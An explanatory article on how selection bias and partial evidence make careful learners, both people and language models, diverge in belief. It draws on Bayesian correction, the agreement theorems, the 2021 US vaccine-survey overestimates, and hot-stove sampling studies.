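# Sampling bias and partial evidence as causes of disagreement among people and language models

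## How selected evidence leads careful learners to different beliefs

Selection bias is the error that arises when some observations are more likely than others to enter a sample. Statisticians mostly worry about it in surveys, but it affects everyone, because everyone learns from a limited set of observations. People learn about the world from the places they have lived, the people they know and the news that reaches them. A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, learns from whatever text its developers collected. Neither set of observations is a random sample, so two learners can reason equally well, hold different beliefs, and move further apart as each gets more evidence from the same sources.

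Selection bias differs from sampling error, which is the chance difference between a random sample and the whole it came from. If someone blindly draws 100 reports from a large pile that is half good and half bad, the share of good ones will typically miss 50% by about five percentage points. With 10,000 reports, the typical miss is half a point. Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but selection bias does not, because it comes from the selection rule, the process that decides which reports reach the learner. A bigger sample from the same process has the same bias, so an enormous survey can be less accurate than a small, less biased one.

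### Bad samples and bad reasoning

Psychologists who study judgment often look for faults in how people think. Benjamin (2018), in *Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases*, a review of this research for economists, uses "bias" for any deviation from correct reasoning about probabilities. By that definition, a person who reasons correctly from a lopsided sample is not biased, even though they can still get the answer wrong.

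In *Beware of samples! A cognitive-ecological sampling approach to judgment biases*, the psychologist Klaus Fiedler (2000) traced biased judgments to the samples people start from. Nobody can directly perceive a risk or a person's ability, so people infer them from samples, which tend to be skewed for systematic reasons, such as what lies nearby and what catches attention. People also lack the ability to see and undo these constraints, so the skew carries over into their conclusions.

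In the standard example, people tend to wrongly rate murder as a more common cause of death than suicide. The usual explanation is that murders come to mind more easily. *The Theoretical Beauty and Fertility of Sampling Approaches* (Fiedler, Juslin and Denrell, 2023) points out that newspapers also report murder more than suicide. The coverage alone could produce the mistake, even if a reader recalled every reported death equally well.

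Researchers can tell whether a bias came from the environment or the mind by recording the sample a person saw and checking whether the bias is already there or appears only in the judgment. Fiedler and colleagues describe an experiment by Prager and colleagues that used this method. Participants rated how likeable a person was from a handful of character traits, which the experimenters drew at random from a known pool. The traits drawn predicted the ratings very well, even when they differed by chance from the pool as a whole. But some traits, such as negative and rare ones, moved the ratings more than their pleasantness alone would explain. So the ratings depended heavily on the sample, but also on how participants weighed the traits in it.

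A bad sample is hard to separate from bad reasoning in one case, called selection neglect, where a person treats a selected sample as if it were random. Benjamin notes recent work which concludes that people tend to do this. It seems fair to call it a reasoning error when the person could have known about the selection and ignored it, but not when they had no way of finding out.

### Anna and Ben

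Suppose patients file true reports on a new clinic, half of them good and half bad. Anna reads them through a channel that passes every good report and a quarter of the bad ones. Out of every 100 reports, 50 good ones and 12.5 bad ones reach her, so 80% of what she sees is good. Ben's channel does the reverse, so 20% of what he sees is good. Anna and Ben each have partial evidence, which is true but is only part of what bears on the question.

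Let both start with an open mind, treating every possible share of good reports as equally likely, and let both update correctly on the assumption that their reports are a random sample. After $k$ good reports out of $n$, the right estimate under that assumption is $(k+1)/(n+2)$. If each stream contains exactly its expected share, this happens:

| Reports each has read | Anna's estimate | Ben's estimate | Uncertainty (one standard deviation) |
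|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 29 points |
| 10 | 75% | 25% | 12 points |
| 100 | 79.4% | 20.6% | 4 points |
| 1,000 | 79.9% | 20.1% | 1.3 points |
| 10,000 | 80.0% | 20.0% | 0.4 points |

Before the first report arrived, Anna and Ben had the same best guess, and it was exactly right. As they read the reports, each became more confident, but their estimates moved away from the truth in opposite directions, even though neither made an arithmetic mistake. This is belief divergence, a lasting difference between two learners' estimates of the same thing.

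If Anna knows her selection rule, she can easily correct for it. Of her 1,000 reports, 800 are good and 200 are bad. She divides each count by its pass rate, which gives 800/1 = 800 good and 200/0.25 = 800 bad, or 50% good. Ben does the same with his numbers and also gets 50%. Statisticians call this inverse-probability weighting. It loses some precision, so Anna's corrected 1,000 reports are worth about as much as 640 random ones.

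Zhao (2026), in *Social Learning with Selective Sampling*, proves that the repair also works in a harder setting, where people act one after another and each sees only some of the earlier decisions. An online shop, for example, may display purchases more often than decisions not to buy. People who know the display rates can correct for them and learn the truth in the long run. They can also learn from what is missing. Suppose Anna knows that patients filed 1,600 reports and that her channel never drops a good one. She can then infer that the 600 missing reports are all bad, and that there were 800 of each kind, without knowing the figure of one quarter. In Zhao's model, people can still learn the truth when one kind of decision is completely invisible, provided that they know who is missing and the other kinds show up reliably enough.

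This correction depends on knowing the selection rule. If Anna believes that half the bad reports get through, her corrected estimate is 67%. If she believes that a tenth do, it is 29%. She can't tell from her own stream which belief is right. A stream that is 80% good is consistent with a clinic where 80% of reports are good and there is no filter, one where 50% are good and the filter passes one bad report in four, or one where 20% are good, which is Ben's figure, and the filter passes one in sixteen. Zhao finds that the problem can be worse when people learn from each other. Arbitrarily small errors about the selection rule can make learning fail permanently, because people wrongly read a missing decision as proof of one particular choice. No margin of error is safe under every rule, though a particular small error need not cause failure under all of them.

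### Bayes' rule with a selection rule in it

Bayes' rule is the standard recipe for updating beliefs on evidence. Write $\theta$ for the true share of good reports, $\pi(\theta)$ for what Anna believed about it beforehand (her prior), and $x_1,\dots,x_n$ for the reports she reads. If she ignores selection, her updated belief (her posterior) is

$$p(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid\theta).$$

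Now let $s(x)$ be the probability that a report of kind $x$ gets through. What Anna should use is the probability of each report given that it reached her:

$$p(\theta\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(x_i\mid\theta)\,s(x_i)}{\alpha(\theta)},\qquad \alpha(\theta)=\sum_x p(x\mid\theta)\,s(x).$$

The factor $\alpha(\theta)$ is the fraction of all reports that would get through if the true share were $\theta$. For Anna it is $\theta+(1-\theta)/4$. The term $s(x_i)$ in the numerator does not depend on $\theta$, so it does not affect her conclusion, and the correction comes entirely from dividing by $\alpha(\theta)$.

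Suppose Anna has read 100 reports, 80 of them good. Under the first formula, those reports are more than 200 million times as probable if the true share of good reports is 80% as they are if it is 50%. The second formula favours 50% by nearly 100,000 to one, because if 80% of all reports were good, Anna's channel would show her about 94% good ones, and only 80% of those she has read are good.

Astronomers constantly face this problem because bright objects are easier to detect than faint ones. Mandel, Farr and Gair (2018), in *Extracting distribution parameters from multiple uncertain observations with selection biases*, derive the general formula, which also allows for noisy measurements. They warn that the most common mistake is to include the detection probability in the numerator but omit it from the denominator, where it belongs. Experts have made this mistake too, and the earliest correct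 published solution they know of dates from 2004. Astronomers can also fit the observed distribution first and correct for selection afterwards, as Anna did when she divided her counts. *Accounting for selection biases in population analyses* (2024) treats the two methods as equivalent.

Astronomers have a big advantage over Anna because they can measure their selection rule. They feed simulated signals into their own search software and count how many it detects. Hardly anyone can do that with the news they read.

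### Two theorems about agreement

Two famous results might seem to guarantee that Anna and Ben will end up agreeing.

In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that if two people with different priors watch the same stream of data, their forecasts will converge, provided neither rules out anything the other thinks possible. QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Merging of Opinions* states the result with $P$ and $Q$ as the two people's probabilities over infinite sequences of data. If anything impossible according to $P$ is also impossible according to $Q$, then the largest gap between their forecasts, over all future events, shrinks to zero with probability one according to $Q$. For this to happen with probability one according to $P$ as well, anything impossible according to $Q$ must also be impossible according to $P$.

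QuantEcon illustrates merging with a coin that lands heads 65% of the time. Two observers start out expecting heads on 11% and 89% of tosses. After 600 tosses, their forecasts for the next one differ by just over a percentage point. For a coin with one fixed bias, this convergence strictly follows from a related theorem, but the pattern is the same. If instead one observer is certain the coin lands heads 30% of the time and the other is certain it does so 75% of the time, no number of tosses will change either belief.

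The other theorem, from Aumann's *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), covers the opposite situation, in which two people share a prior and then see different, private evidence. If their posteriors for some event are common knowledge, meaning that each knows both numbers, each knows that the other knows them, and so on, then the two numbers must be equal. In every situation that their common knowledge leaves possible, the first person's probability for the event is the same number, $q_1$, so the average across all those situations is also $q_1$. Likewise, the second person's average is $q_2$. But both averages equal the shared prior's probability for the event, given their common knowledge, so $q_1=q_2$.

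Aumann's own example is a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely beforehand. Each person privately tosses it once. One sees heads and puts the chance of heads next time at 2/3; the other sees tails and puts it at 1/3. When they hear each other's numbers, each can infer the other's toss and move to 1/2. If neither knows how many times the other tossed the coin, they can't infer the evidence from the number alone, because three heads in four tosses also gives 2/3. They may then need several rounds of announcing revised numbers, but by the theorem their numbers will eventually match.

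Anna and Ben share a prior but see different reports, so Blackwell and Dubins' result does not apply to them. Suppose they tell each other their estimates, 80% and 20%. If each assumes the other has read an equally large random sample, they will both settle on 50% and be right, but only because their filters happen to mirror each other. If Ben had been reading Anna's channel, or another with the same tilt, they would have agreed on 80% from the start and probably taken the agreement as confirmation.

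Anna and Ben may also fail to agree at all if each trusts their own channel and suspects the other's, since neither then has much reason to change their mind. Aumann's theorem can include unknown selection rules, because a complete description of the world includes how each person got their information. But the two must then also share a prior about those rules, and they don't if each thinks only the other's news is slanted. The theorem also requires their posteriors to be common knowledge, which is far from true of people who never talk or don't believe each other when they do.

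Showing Anna and Ben the same reports would help less than one might hope. Suppose both use Anna's channel, but Anna is convinced that it has no filter and Ben is convinced that it drops three in four bad reports. Both will always forecast an 80% chance that the next report is good. They will never agree about the clinic, though, because Anna takes the 80% at face value and Ben corrects it to 50%. In *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016) make the general point that agreeing about future signals is different from agreeing about the facts behind them.

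In a standard model, two people know how the signals arise and are sure to agree eventually. Acemoglu and colleagues also show that any such model can be changed, by adding a vanishingly small uncertainty about the signals, so that both people are nearly certain they will disagree substantially and permanently. Only some kinds of small doubt do this. In their main example, it depends on how much weight each person gives to the signals behaving very differently from what they expect. Agreement survives if that weight falls off exponentially and can break down if it falls off more slowly. Such doubts are often sensible. They note that traces of radioactive residue at three sites suggest a secret weapons programme, but traces in every building in the country suggest a faulty instrument.

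People's beliefs can grow further apart even when they share the same evidence and there is no doubt about how it arose. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart imagine two polling experts and an election with two candidates from each of two parties. Both experts learn who won the primaries. One thinks the first party has picked its weaker candidate, and lowers her estimate of its chance of winning from 42% to 33%. The other thinks it has picked the strongest candidate in the race, and raises his estimate from 58% to 67%. Both updated correctly, so a widening gap between two people does not prove that either reasoned badly or that the evidence was filtered.

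### What a language model learns from its corpus

Developers build a language model in stages. The first and largest is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in an enormous body of writing, its corpus. At every position the model gives a probability to each possible next piece. An automatic procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the pieces that really came next get higher probabilities. The quantity that it drives down is the cross-entropy,

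$$H(p,q)=-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=H(p)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q),$$

where $p$ is how often each continuation occurs in the corpus and $q$ is the probability that the model gives it. Nothing about the model can change $H(p)$. The last term measures the mismatch between $q$ and $p$, and it reaches zero only when the two are equal. So the best possible score goes to a model that reproduces the corpus. The world appears nowhere in the formula, except through what people wrote about it.

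Suppose a model is trained only on the reports that reached Anna. If it gives "good" a probability of 80%, its average loss on that word is 0.50 (in natural-log units), compared with 0.69 if it gives the clinic's true figure of 50%. Training will therefore push the model away from the true figure and towards the proportion in Anna's inbox. More text from the same channel would only make the model match the inbox more closely.

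However, a large model predicts text in context rather than just tallying sentences, and its corpus may well include articles that explain how Anna's channel works, or a table with the full count. The model can use these to answer 50% when someone asks for the clinic's overall record. Whether it does depends on what the corpus contains and how the question is worded. Post-training, the later stage that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can change its answers again. Because answers can vary in these ways, a "model's belief" here means whatever the model consistently asserts or treats as probable, and implies nothing about inner experience.

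Every corpus is also skewed before any developer makes a choice, because people write about remarkable events more often than ordinary ones. This tendency is known as reporting bias. If a region has 10 murders and 20 suicides a year, and its newspapers run one story on every murder but on only one suicide in ten, they will publish ten stories about murder and two about suicide. A reader who relies on the number of stories will conclude that murders are 83% of these deaths, when the true share is 33%.

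Anna's repair would work here too, but it needs the pass rates, which have to come from outside the newspapers, such as from a register of deaths. A corpus may contain both the register and the newspapers. A model trained on it may then repeat the official figures correctly when a user asks for them. If the user asks it to continue a news story about a suspicious death, it will probably favour murder as the cause, which is correct as a prediction about news stories.

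## A vaccine survey with 250,000 answers a week that was wrong

In early 2021, as the United States rolled out its COVID-19 vaccines, several large surveys asked Americans whether they had had a dose. Pollsters seldom learn how wrong they are except after elections, but this time state and local offices were counting the doses, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) published the totals. Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues (2021) compared three surveys with the CDC's count in *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*.

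The Delphi Group at Carnegie Mellon University ran the largest survey with Facebook, which showed invitations to randomly chosen users at the top of their news feeds. The Census Bureau's Household Pulse survey sent texts and emails to a random sample of households. The smallest survey, run by the news site Axios and the polling company Ipsos, used a standing panel that Ipsos recruits by post from a national list of addresses. Ipsos gives panellists without home internet a tablet and internet access.

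| Survey | Answers | Share of those invited who answered | Overestimate in mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi–Facebook | 250,000 a week | about 1% | 17 points |
| Census Household Pulse | 75,000 a round | 6–8% | 14 points |
| Axios–Ipsos | 1,000 a round | about 50% | 4.2 points |

The CDC's count was also imperfect, because some reports arrived late. Even if it was off by 5%, the Delphi–Facebook error would have been between 14 and 20 points, compared with 1 to 7 for Axios–Ipsos. The CDC's figure fell within the Axios–Ipsos margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. For the week ending 20 March, Delphi–Facebook estimated that 46% of adults had received a dose, with a margin of error of about a quarter of a point by the usual formula. The CDC's figure was 35.2%.

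### Three factors in every error

One of the paper's authors, the statistician Xiao-Li Meng, had already worked out how such errors arise. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, starts with a population of $N$ people. Let $Y$ be 1 for each person who has had a dose and 0 for everyone else, and let $R$ be 1 for each person whose answer is in the data and 0 for everyone else. With a bar for the average over the whole population, $\bar R$ is the share of people in the sample, $f$. The sample's average is $\overline{RY}/\bar R$, so its error is

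$$\frac{\overline{RY}}{\bar R}-\bar Y=\frac{\overline{RY}-\bar R\,\bar Y}{\bar R}=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(R,Y)}{f}.$$

A covariance is a correlation multiplied by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. Substituting these gives

$$\text{error}=\rho\times\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\times\sigma_Y .$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and having had a dose, and $\sigma_Y$ is the standard deviation of the answer, which is largest when the population is evenly split. The middle factor shrinks as the sample covers more of the population. The identity follows from algebra and holds for any sample, random or not, as long as people answer truthfully.

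In the week ending 20 March, Delphi–Facebook had answers from about one adult in a thousand, so the middle factor was about 32. The standard deviation was 0.48. If we treat the published figure as a plain average, the error of 10.8 points implies a correlation of about 0.007, which most researchers would call no correlation.

In a random sample, the correlation is far smaller. It differs from zero only by chance, typically by about $1/\sqrt N$, which is 0.00006 for 255 million adults. Multiplying that by 32 and 0.48 gives an error of about a tenth of a percentage point. The survey's correlation, and therefore its error, was over a hundred times larger. If the correlation stays fixed as the population grows, the error grows in proportion to $\sqrt N$ relative to that of a random sample of the same size. Meng calls this the law of large populations.

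Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, the size of the random sample that would be equally accurate on average:

$$n_{\text{eff}}\approx\frac{f}{1-f}\times\frac{1}{\rho^2}.$$

The effective sample size for that week in March was about 20 people. Bradley and colleagues estimated that Delphi–Facebook's was below 10 in April, and that Household Pulse's was over 99% smaller than its nominal size by May. The reduction was much smaller for Axios–Ipsos. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (Yang, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) reports that its median effective sample size between February and May was 859.

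Meng's own example is the 2016 US presidential election. At a rough guess, all the polls from the final weeks together reached 1% of eligible voters ($f=0.01$), or 2.3 million people. From a large election survey, Meng estimated a correlation of about −0.005 between supporting Donald Trump and saying so to a pollster. The effective sample size is then $1/(99\times0.005^2)$, or about 400.

A slight difference in response rates can produce a correlation that small. If the electorate is evenly split, and 0.95% of Trump's supporters answer compared with 1.05% of everyone else, the polls will put Trump's support at 47.5%. That is an error of 2.5 points, which is typical for a random sample of 400. Even if the gap in response rates were a tenth as large, the 2.3 million answers would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 40,000.

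### Why the margin of error misleads most in the largest sample

A reported margin of error covers only sampling error, not selection bias. Suppose a poll has a constant bias of 2.5 points, as in the election example, and reports the usual margin of two standard errors:

| Sample size | Reported margin | Chance that the margin includes the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±10 points | 93% |
| 400 | ±5 points | 84% |
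| 1,600 | ±2.5 points | 50% |
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 0.1% |
| 2.3 million | ±0.07 points | practically zero |

The poll would be just as biased with 100 people as with 2.3 million, but its margin of error would be so wide that the bias would hardly matter. As the sample grows, the margin of error shrinks around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

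### What weighting can repair

Survey teams know that respondents are not typical, so they weight the answers. Only 14% of Household Pulse's respondents had no education beyond high school, compared with 39% of adults, so each of them had to count for nearly three people. This is the same correction Anna made to her clinic reports, here with pass rates estimated from census data.

Household Pulse used weighting to bring that group up to its correct 39%, but still overestimated vaccination by more than ten points in late May. Delphi–Facebook did not weight on education, and that group made up only 21% of its weighted sample. People with less education were less likely to have had a dose, so their underrepresentation explains part of Delphi–Facebook's larger error.

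Weights can correct the size of a group, but not for differences in who answers within it. Suppose 40% of a group have had a dose, and those people are twice as likely to answer as the rest. Then 57% of the group's answers will be "yes", whatever weight the survey gives the group. Very unequal weights also leave less usable information in the sample, so they make the estimate worse unless they reduce the correlation between answering and vaccination.

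Bradley and colleagues tested how much the weights mattered by reweighting one round of Axios–Ipsos data with Delphi–Facebook's cruder method, based on age and gender. This raised the overestimate by about one point, to two points, when Delphi–Facebook's own overestimate was 11 points. Dropping the 21 panellists who had been offline until Ipsos connected them added only half a point. Most of the difference between the surveys must therefore have had another cause, probably who agreed to take part.

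Andridge (2023), in *Using Proxy Pattern-Mixture Models to Explain Bias in Estimates of COVID-19 Vaccine*, suggests that people who opposed the vaccine were less willing to answer questions about the pandemic, perhaps especially when the government was asking. Andridge's model represents this with a parameter between 0 and 1. At 0, whether people answer depends only on traits such as age and education, which weighting can correct for. At 1, it depends on their inclination to get vaccinated. The parameter's value can't be determined from the survey data, so the model averages over all possible values.

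The resulting ranges included the CDC's figure in every round of both big surveys. They were also far wider than the official margins of error, as they should be when the selection rule is unknown. With the dial set halfway, the estimate for Delphi–Facebook was close to the truth throughout. But Andridge made these estimates after the CDC's figures were known, and the model assumes that hidden selection runs in the same direction as visible selection. The respondents' demographics already suggested that they were more vaccinated than average, so the model lowers the estimate further. If the hidden selection had run the opposite way, the model would have made the estimate worse.

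A small survey with a good response rate can also be wrong. Two of three other small or medium-sized online polls that Bradley and colleagues checked also missed the CDC's figure. In India, Yang and colleagues examined a telephone survey that had 2,700 answers a week and a response rate of 55%, and was weighted for six characteristics. It overestimated vaccination by 14 points on average. The Indian version of the Facebook survey, with 25,000 answers a week, was off by 37 points, and its estimates were typically as accurate as those from a random sample of two people.

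### Can a biased survey still track change?

In *Big data, big problems* (2021), Alex Reinhart and Ryan Tibshirani of the Delphi Group replied to an earlier version of the Nature paper. They agree that their survey overestimated vaccination, but say they built it to detect changes quickly and locally, such as a jump in symptoms in one county. That takes a lot of answers, and a steady bias does no harm, because a survey that is always ten points too high still measures every rise and fall correctly.

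They also object that Meng's identity treats every error as a selection problem. Some people may have falsely said they were vaccinated because it felt like the acceptable answer. Axios–Ipsos asked people whether they knew anyone who had received the vaccine, with "Yes, I have" as one of the options, which may have made it easier for unvaccinated people to answer truthfully. Nobody had tested the different wordings on the same population, so it is unclear how much of the gap this explains.

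The bias grew from a few percentage points in January to 17 in May. Reinhart and Tibshirani show that this can happen even if nobody's willingness to answer changes. Suppose half of all adults are keen on vaccines and half are wary, and the keen group is four times as likely to answer. The keen group then supplies 80% of the answers. When 20% of the keen group and 10% of the wary group have had a dose, the true rate is 15% and the survey estimate is 18%. Once those figures reach 80% and 40%, the true rate is 60% and the survey estimate is 72%, so the error has grown from 3 points to 12.

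This is a good response to the claim that the survey was deteriorating, but it only weakly supports using the survey to measure change. In the example, the true rate rose by 45 points and the survey showed a rise of 54.

Yang and colleagues tested the claim on the real data. Between early February and mid-May, the survey's estimate of weekly change was typically off by only 0.7 points. Its median effective sample size was 10,113 for weekly change, compared with 15 for the level. But the weekly errors mostly went in the same direction, so they added up. Over the whole period, the survey's figure rose 56 points, from 21% to 77%, while the CDC's rose 46 points, from 16% to 62%. Applying Yang and colleagues' formula for effective sample size to that three-month change gives about 40, so the survey measured weekly change well but change over the whole period poorly.

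The survey did better at ranking the states. The rank correlation between its ranking and the CDC's was only 0.31 in late March (1 would be a perfect match), but it rose to 0.78 by May. Reinhart and Tibshirani point out that the states were hard to tell apart in March, when their rates all lay between about 20% and 40%. In their simulations, even the March ranking was as good as one from a random sample of nearly 4,000 people, which is far more than 20 but a small fraction of 250,000.

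### From a survey to a corpus

Doubling a corpus by collecting more of the same kinds of text leaves its selection bias unchanged, just as sending twice as many Facebook invitations would leave a survey's bias unchanged. Developers can weight a corpus by showing a model some kinds of text more often, but this has the same limit as weighting a survey, because repeating the few texts that a group has published does not reveal what its other members would have written.

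Meng's formula is much harder to apply to a language model's training data, because it needs a definite population, such as the adults of the United States. A corpus of trillions of words might be a sample of everything ever published, of everything people have said, or of what people believe today, and its bias would be different in each case. Pollsters face a mild form of this problem with "likely voters". Andridge notes that population figures for this group are hard to find because it keeps changing. Most questions people ask a chatbot also have no equivalent of the CDC's count to check the answer against.

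The formula also applies only to averages, and Meng treats predictions about individuals as a separate, harder problem. A language model does more than average its corpus. It predicts text in context, so the same corpus may lead to good answers on one question and bad answers on another. A corpus therefore has no single effective sample size. Researchers can still pick a narrow question with a known answer, such as how many adults had received a dose by mid-May 2021, and compare the model's answer with the official count.

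## People who avoid what once went badly

People gather much of their evidence themselves, unlike Anna and Ben, who had no say in which clinic reports reached them, or pollsters, who can't decide who answers. What people try next depends on how things have gone so far. This is called adaptive sampling.

Someone who stops trying something after a bad first experience never finds out if that experience was misleading, while someone whose first experience was misleadingly good goes back and learns better. This is called the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat which has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a hot one again, but will never sit on a cold one either. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, offered it as an explanation of why people and organisations seem to dislike risk and change.

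### A restaurant that is good half the time

Suppose a restaurant is equally likely to serve a good meal, worth +1, or a bad one, worth −1, so its true average is 0. A diner tries it once and returns for a second meal only if the first was good. The diner judges the restaurant by the average of the meals eaten.

| What the diner eats | Probability | Final impression |
|---|---|---|
| Bad meal, no return | 1/2 | −1 |
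| Good meal, then a bad one | 1/4 | 0 |
| Two good meals | 1/4 | +1 |

The average final impression is −0.25. Half of all diners end up with too low an opinion of the restaurant, and a quarter with too high an opinion.

Of four typical diners, two leave after one bad meal, one has a good meal and a bad one, and one has two good meals. Together they eat six meals, three good and three bad, and no channel hides any of them. The bias appears when each diner forms a separate average, because one diner's single bad meal then counts as much as another diner's two meals. Someone with all the diners' records could remove the bias by counting meals instead of diners, but a diner who left has only one meal to go on.

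More chances to return make the average worse. Suppose diners keep going back, up to a limit of $n$ meals, for as long as their own average stays above zero. Those who start with a bad meal always end at −1. The rest start with a total of +1, and later meals add nothing to that on average. Anyone in this group who quits early does so with a total of exactly 0, so the whole surplus belongs to those who eat all $n$ meals, and the group's average impression is $1/n$. Over all diners, the average is

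$$\tfrac12\times(-1)+\tfrac12\times\tfrac1n=-\tfrac12\left(1-\tfrac1n\right).$$

| Most meals allowed | Average impression | Too low | Correct | Too high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| 2 | −0.25 | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 10 | −0.45 | 50% | 38% | 12% |
| 100 | −0.495 | 50% | 46% | 4% |

The extra meals correct nearly everyone who was too impressed and nobody who left disappointed.

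Two diners who follow the same rule can still disagree. With at most two meals each, the chance that one finishes at −1 and the other at +1 is one in four. If both ate two meals regardless, the chance would be one in eight, and further meals would bring them closer together, whereas under the rule the diner at −1 stays there.

This can also happen when a diner goes back less often instead of giving up completely. *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) analyses learners who take a smaller sample after a bad start, like a firm that prefers graduates of one university but hires a few from another when it can't find enough. In one example, payoffs follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The learner observes two payoffs, then ten more if their average is positive but only one more if it is negative. Ten new payoffs bring a first average of +1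 down to about 0.17 on average, while one new payoff brings a first average of −1 up only to −0.67. Across all learners, the final average has a mean of −0.14, and 59% end below zero.

This bias fades if sampling continues for long enough. It reverses if bad early results lead people to sample more. For example, a doctor who repeats only the alarming tests will correct false alarms but miss falsely reassuring results, so they will be too optimistic on average.

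The bias grows with the spread of the payoffs, so it can look like a dislike of risk. Suppose a second restaurant opens next door and always serves a meal worth exactly 0. Half of the first restaurant's diners will switch to it after one meal, even if none of them dislikes risk and the two places are equally good on average.

There is some evidence of this outside the laboratory. An online overview, *Hot Stove Effect*, describes a study by Dittmar and Duchin of chief executives and finance chiefs. Those who had worked at a firm that went bankrupt or suffered another financial shock later took on less debt and invested less. That fits the theory, but these managers may also have learned something true about debt from the shock. Researchers can more easily tell which explanation is correct in an experiment, where they know the right answer.

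### Good beans that nobody eats

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, had students play a computer game about beans that varied in shape and number of speckles. Some beans gave the player 10 units of energy, others took 10 away, and every turn used up one unit. Players earned five cents for each unit they had left at the end. Good and bad beans formed scattered clusters across the range of shapes and speckle counts, so a simple rule such as "avoid speckles" didn't work. A player who refused a bean didn't find out whether it was good or bad.

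In the first experiment, 88 students played a game in which they saw 36 beans three times each. They ate good beans at about the same rate throughout, and all their improvement came from learning to avoid bad ones. They then sorted beans into good and bad without feedback, classifying 77% of the bad beans correctly but only 61% of the good ones, where guessing would give 50%.

The second experiment tested whether the gap arose because bad outcomes hold people's attention better. Half of its 208 students were shown what each bean they refused would have done. If attention were the cause, the gap should have remained for these students, but it vanished. It was large for those who saw only the effects of the beans they chose. Wording the instructions in terms of gaining points or avoiding losses made no difference.

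Encouraging players to take risks also narrowed the gap between what they learned about good and bad beans. Players accepted 73% of the beans they saw when a good bean added 10 points and a bad one subtracted 2, compared with 63% when a good bean added 2 and a bad one subtracted 10.

In the last experiment, 75 players received a tip about circular beans with few speckles, supposedly from earlier players who had done well. Some of the tips were false. Players who wrongly believed that these beans were good tried them, and by the fourth encounter were avoiding them as often as players who had received a correct warning. Most players who wrongly believed that the beans were bad avoided them and so never learned that they were good. In an earlier version with a milder, less convincing tip, this difference appeared only among the roughly half of players who had acted on the tip.

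Sampling explains only part of what the players did. When an unfamiliar bean was equally similar to good and bad ones, they tended to call it bad, even if they had received feedback on every bean. Eiser, Fazio and colleagues (2003), in *Connectionist Simulation of Attitude Learning*, trained a small neural network on the same task. With feedback on every bean, it made no mistakes. With feedback only on the beans it "ate", it correctly classified nearly all the bad ones but only 70% of the good ones. It had no bias against unfamiliar beans beyond what this gap would produce. So the feedback rule is enough to create the gap in learning, but the players were probably already wary of unfamiliar beans before the task.

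### Why most people disapprove of someone

*Why Most People Disapprove of Me* (Denrell, 2005) applies the same idea to people. We tend to keep seeing people we like and stop seeing those we don't, so a bad first impression lasts longer than a good one. As with the restaurant, more acquaintances will therefore underrate a person than overrate them.

A bad impression is easier to correct when we can't avoid the person. If a colleague at the next desk is curt on Monday, they have the rest of the week to change our minds, but we may never talk to a curt visitor from another department again. Denrell suggests that this could explain why people think better of those near them and tend to have negative impressions of members of other groups. This can happen without any initial prejudice, although the false tips about beans show how an existing prejudice could survive in the same way.

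Trust is another example. People tend to underestimate how trustworthy others are, and anyone who wrongly decides that a stranger can't be trusted won't lend to that stranger, and so won't find out that the stranger would have paid the money back.

However, Sanbonmatsu and colleagues (2022) point out that more contact can make people like each other less by revealing differences in attitudes and character. This is consistent with Denrell's model, in which extra contact corrects a bad impression that came from bad luck but does not improve an accurate impression of an unpleasant neighbour.

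### Friends who go back together

Friends also expose each other to things they would otherwise avoid. In 2007 Denrell and Gaël Le Mens proposed that this could make friends' opinions more alike even if neither persuaded the other.

Suppose two friends visit the restaurant together. Whether one enjoys a meal is independent of whether the other does, and they return for a second meal if at least one of them liked the first. If they ate separately, their final impressions would be unrelated and would be identical 38% of the time. When they eat together, the impressions have a correlation of 0.28 and are identical 50% of the time, because a bad first impression now becomes permanent only if the friend had one too. The average impression also improves, from −0.25 to −0.125, because a friend who liked the first meal brings the other one back.

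The result depends on how they decide whether to return. If they return only when both liked the first meal, half of all pairs end up at opposite extremes, compared with a quarter if they eat separately. This is because when only one of them enjoyed the first meal, that person never gets the second meal that might have changed their mind.

Konovalova and Le Mens (2024), in *Opinion Homogenization and Polarization*, explain the 2007 model with an exchange student, Florian, who arrives in Barcelona and makes friends who mostly favour Catalan independence. If the first arguments he hears for independence are weak, he will still see others in his friends' posts, some of them better, but if the first arguments against it are weak, he can easily avoid hearing more. He is therefore more likely to end up in favour, even if he has no wish to fit in and doesn't treat his friends' views as evidence.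 If his friends had opposed independence, he would probably have ended up against it. The opinions of two groups that seldom mix can therefore move apart while becoming more uniform within each group. Konovalova and Le Mens offer this as proof that such sampling is sufficient to divide people, and acknowledge that other processes could produce the same pattern.

A group can also keep believing something false. *Information Sampling, Belief Synchronization and Collective Illusions* (Denrell and Le Mens, 2016) uses a model in which people are more likely to try what is popular. If most of them happen to dislike something, few will try it again, so the group is unlikely to discover that it was wrong.

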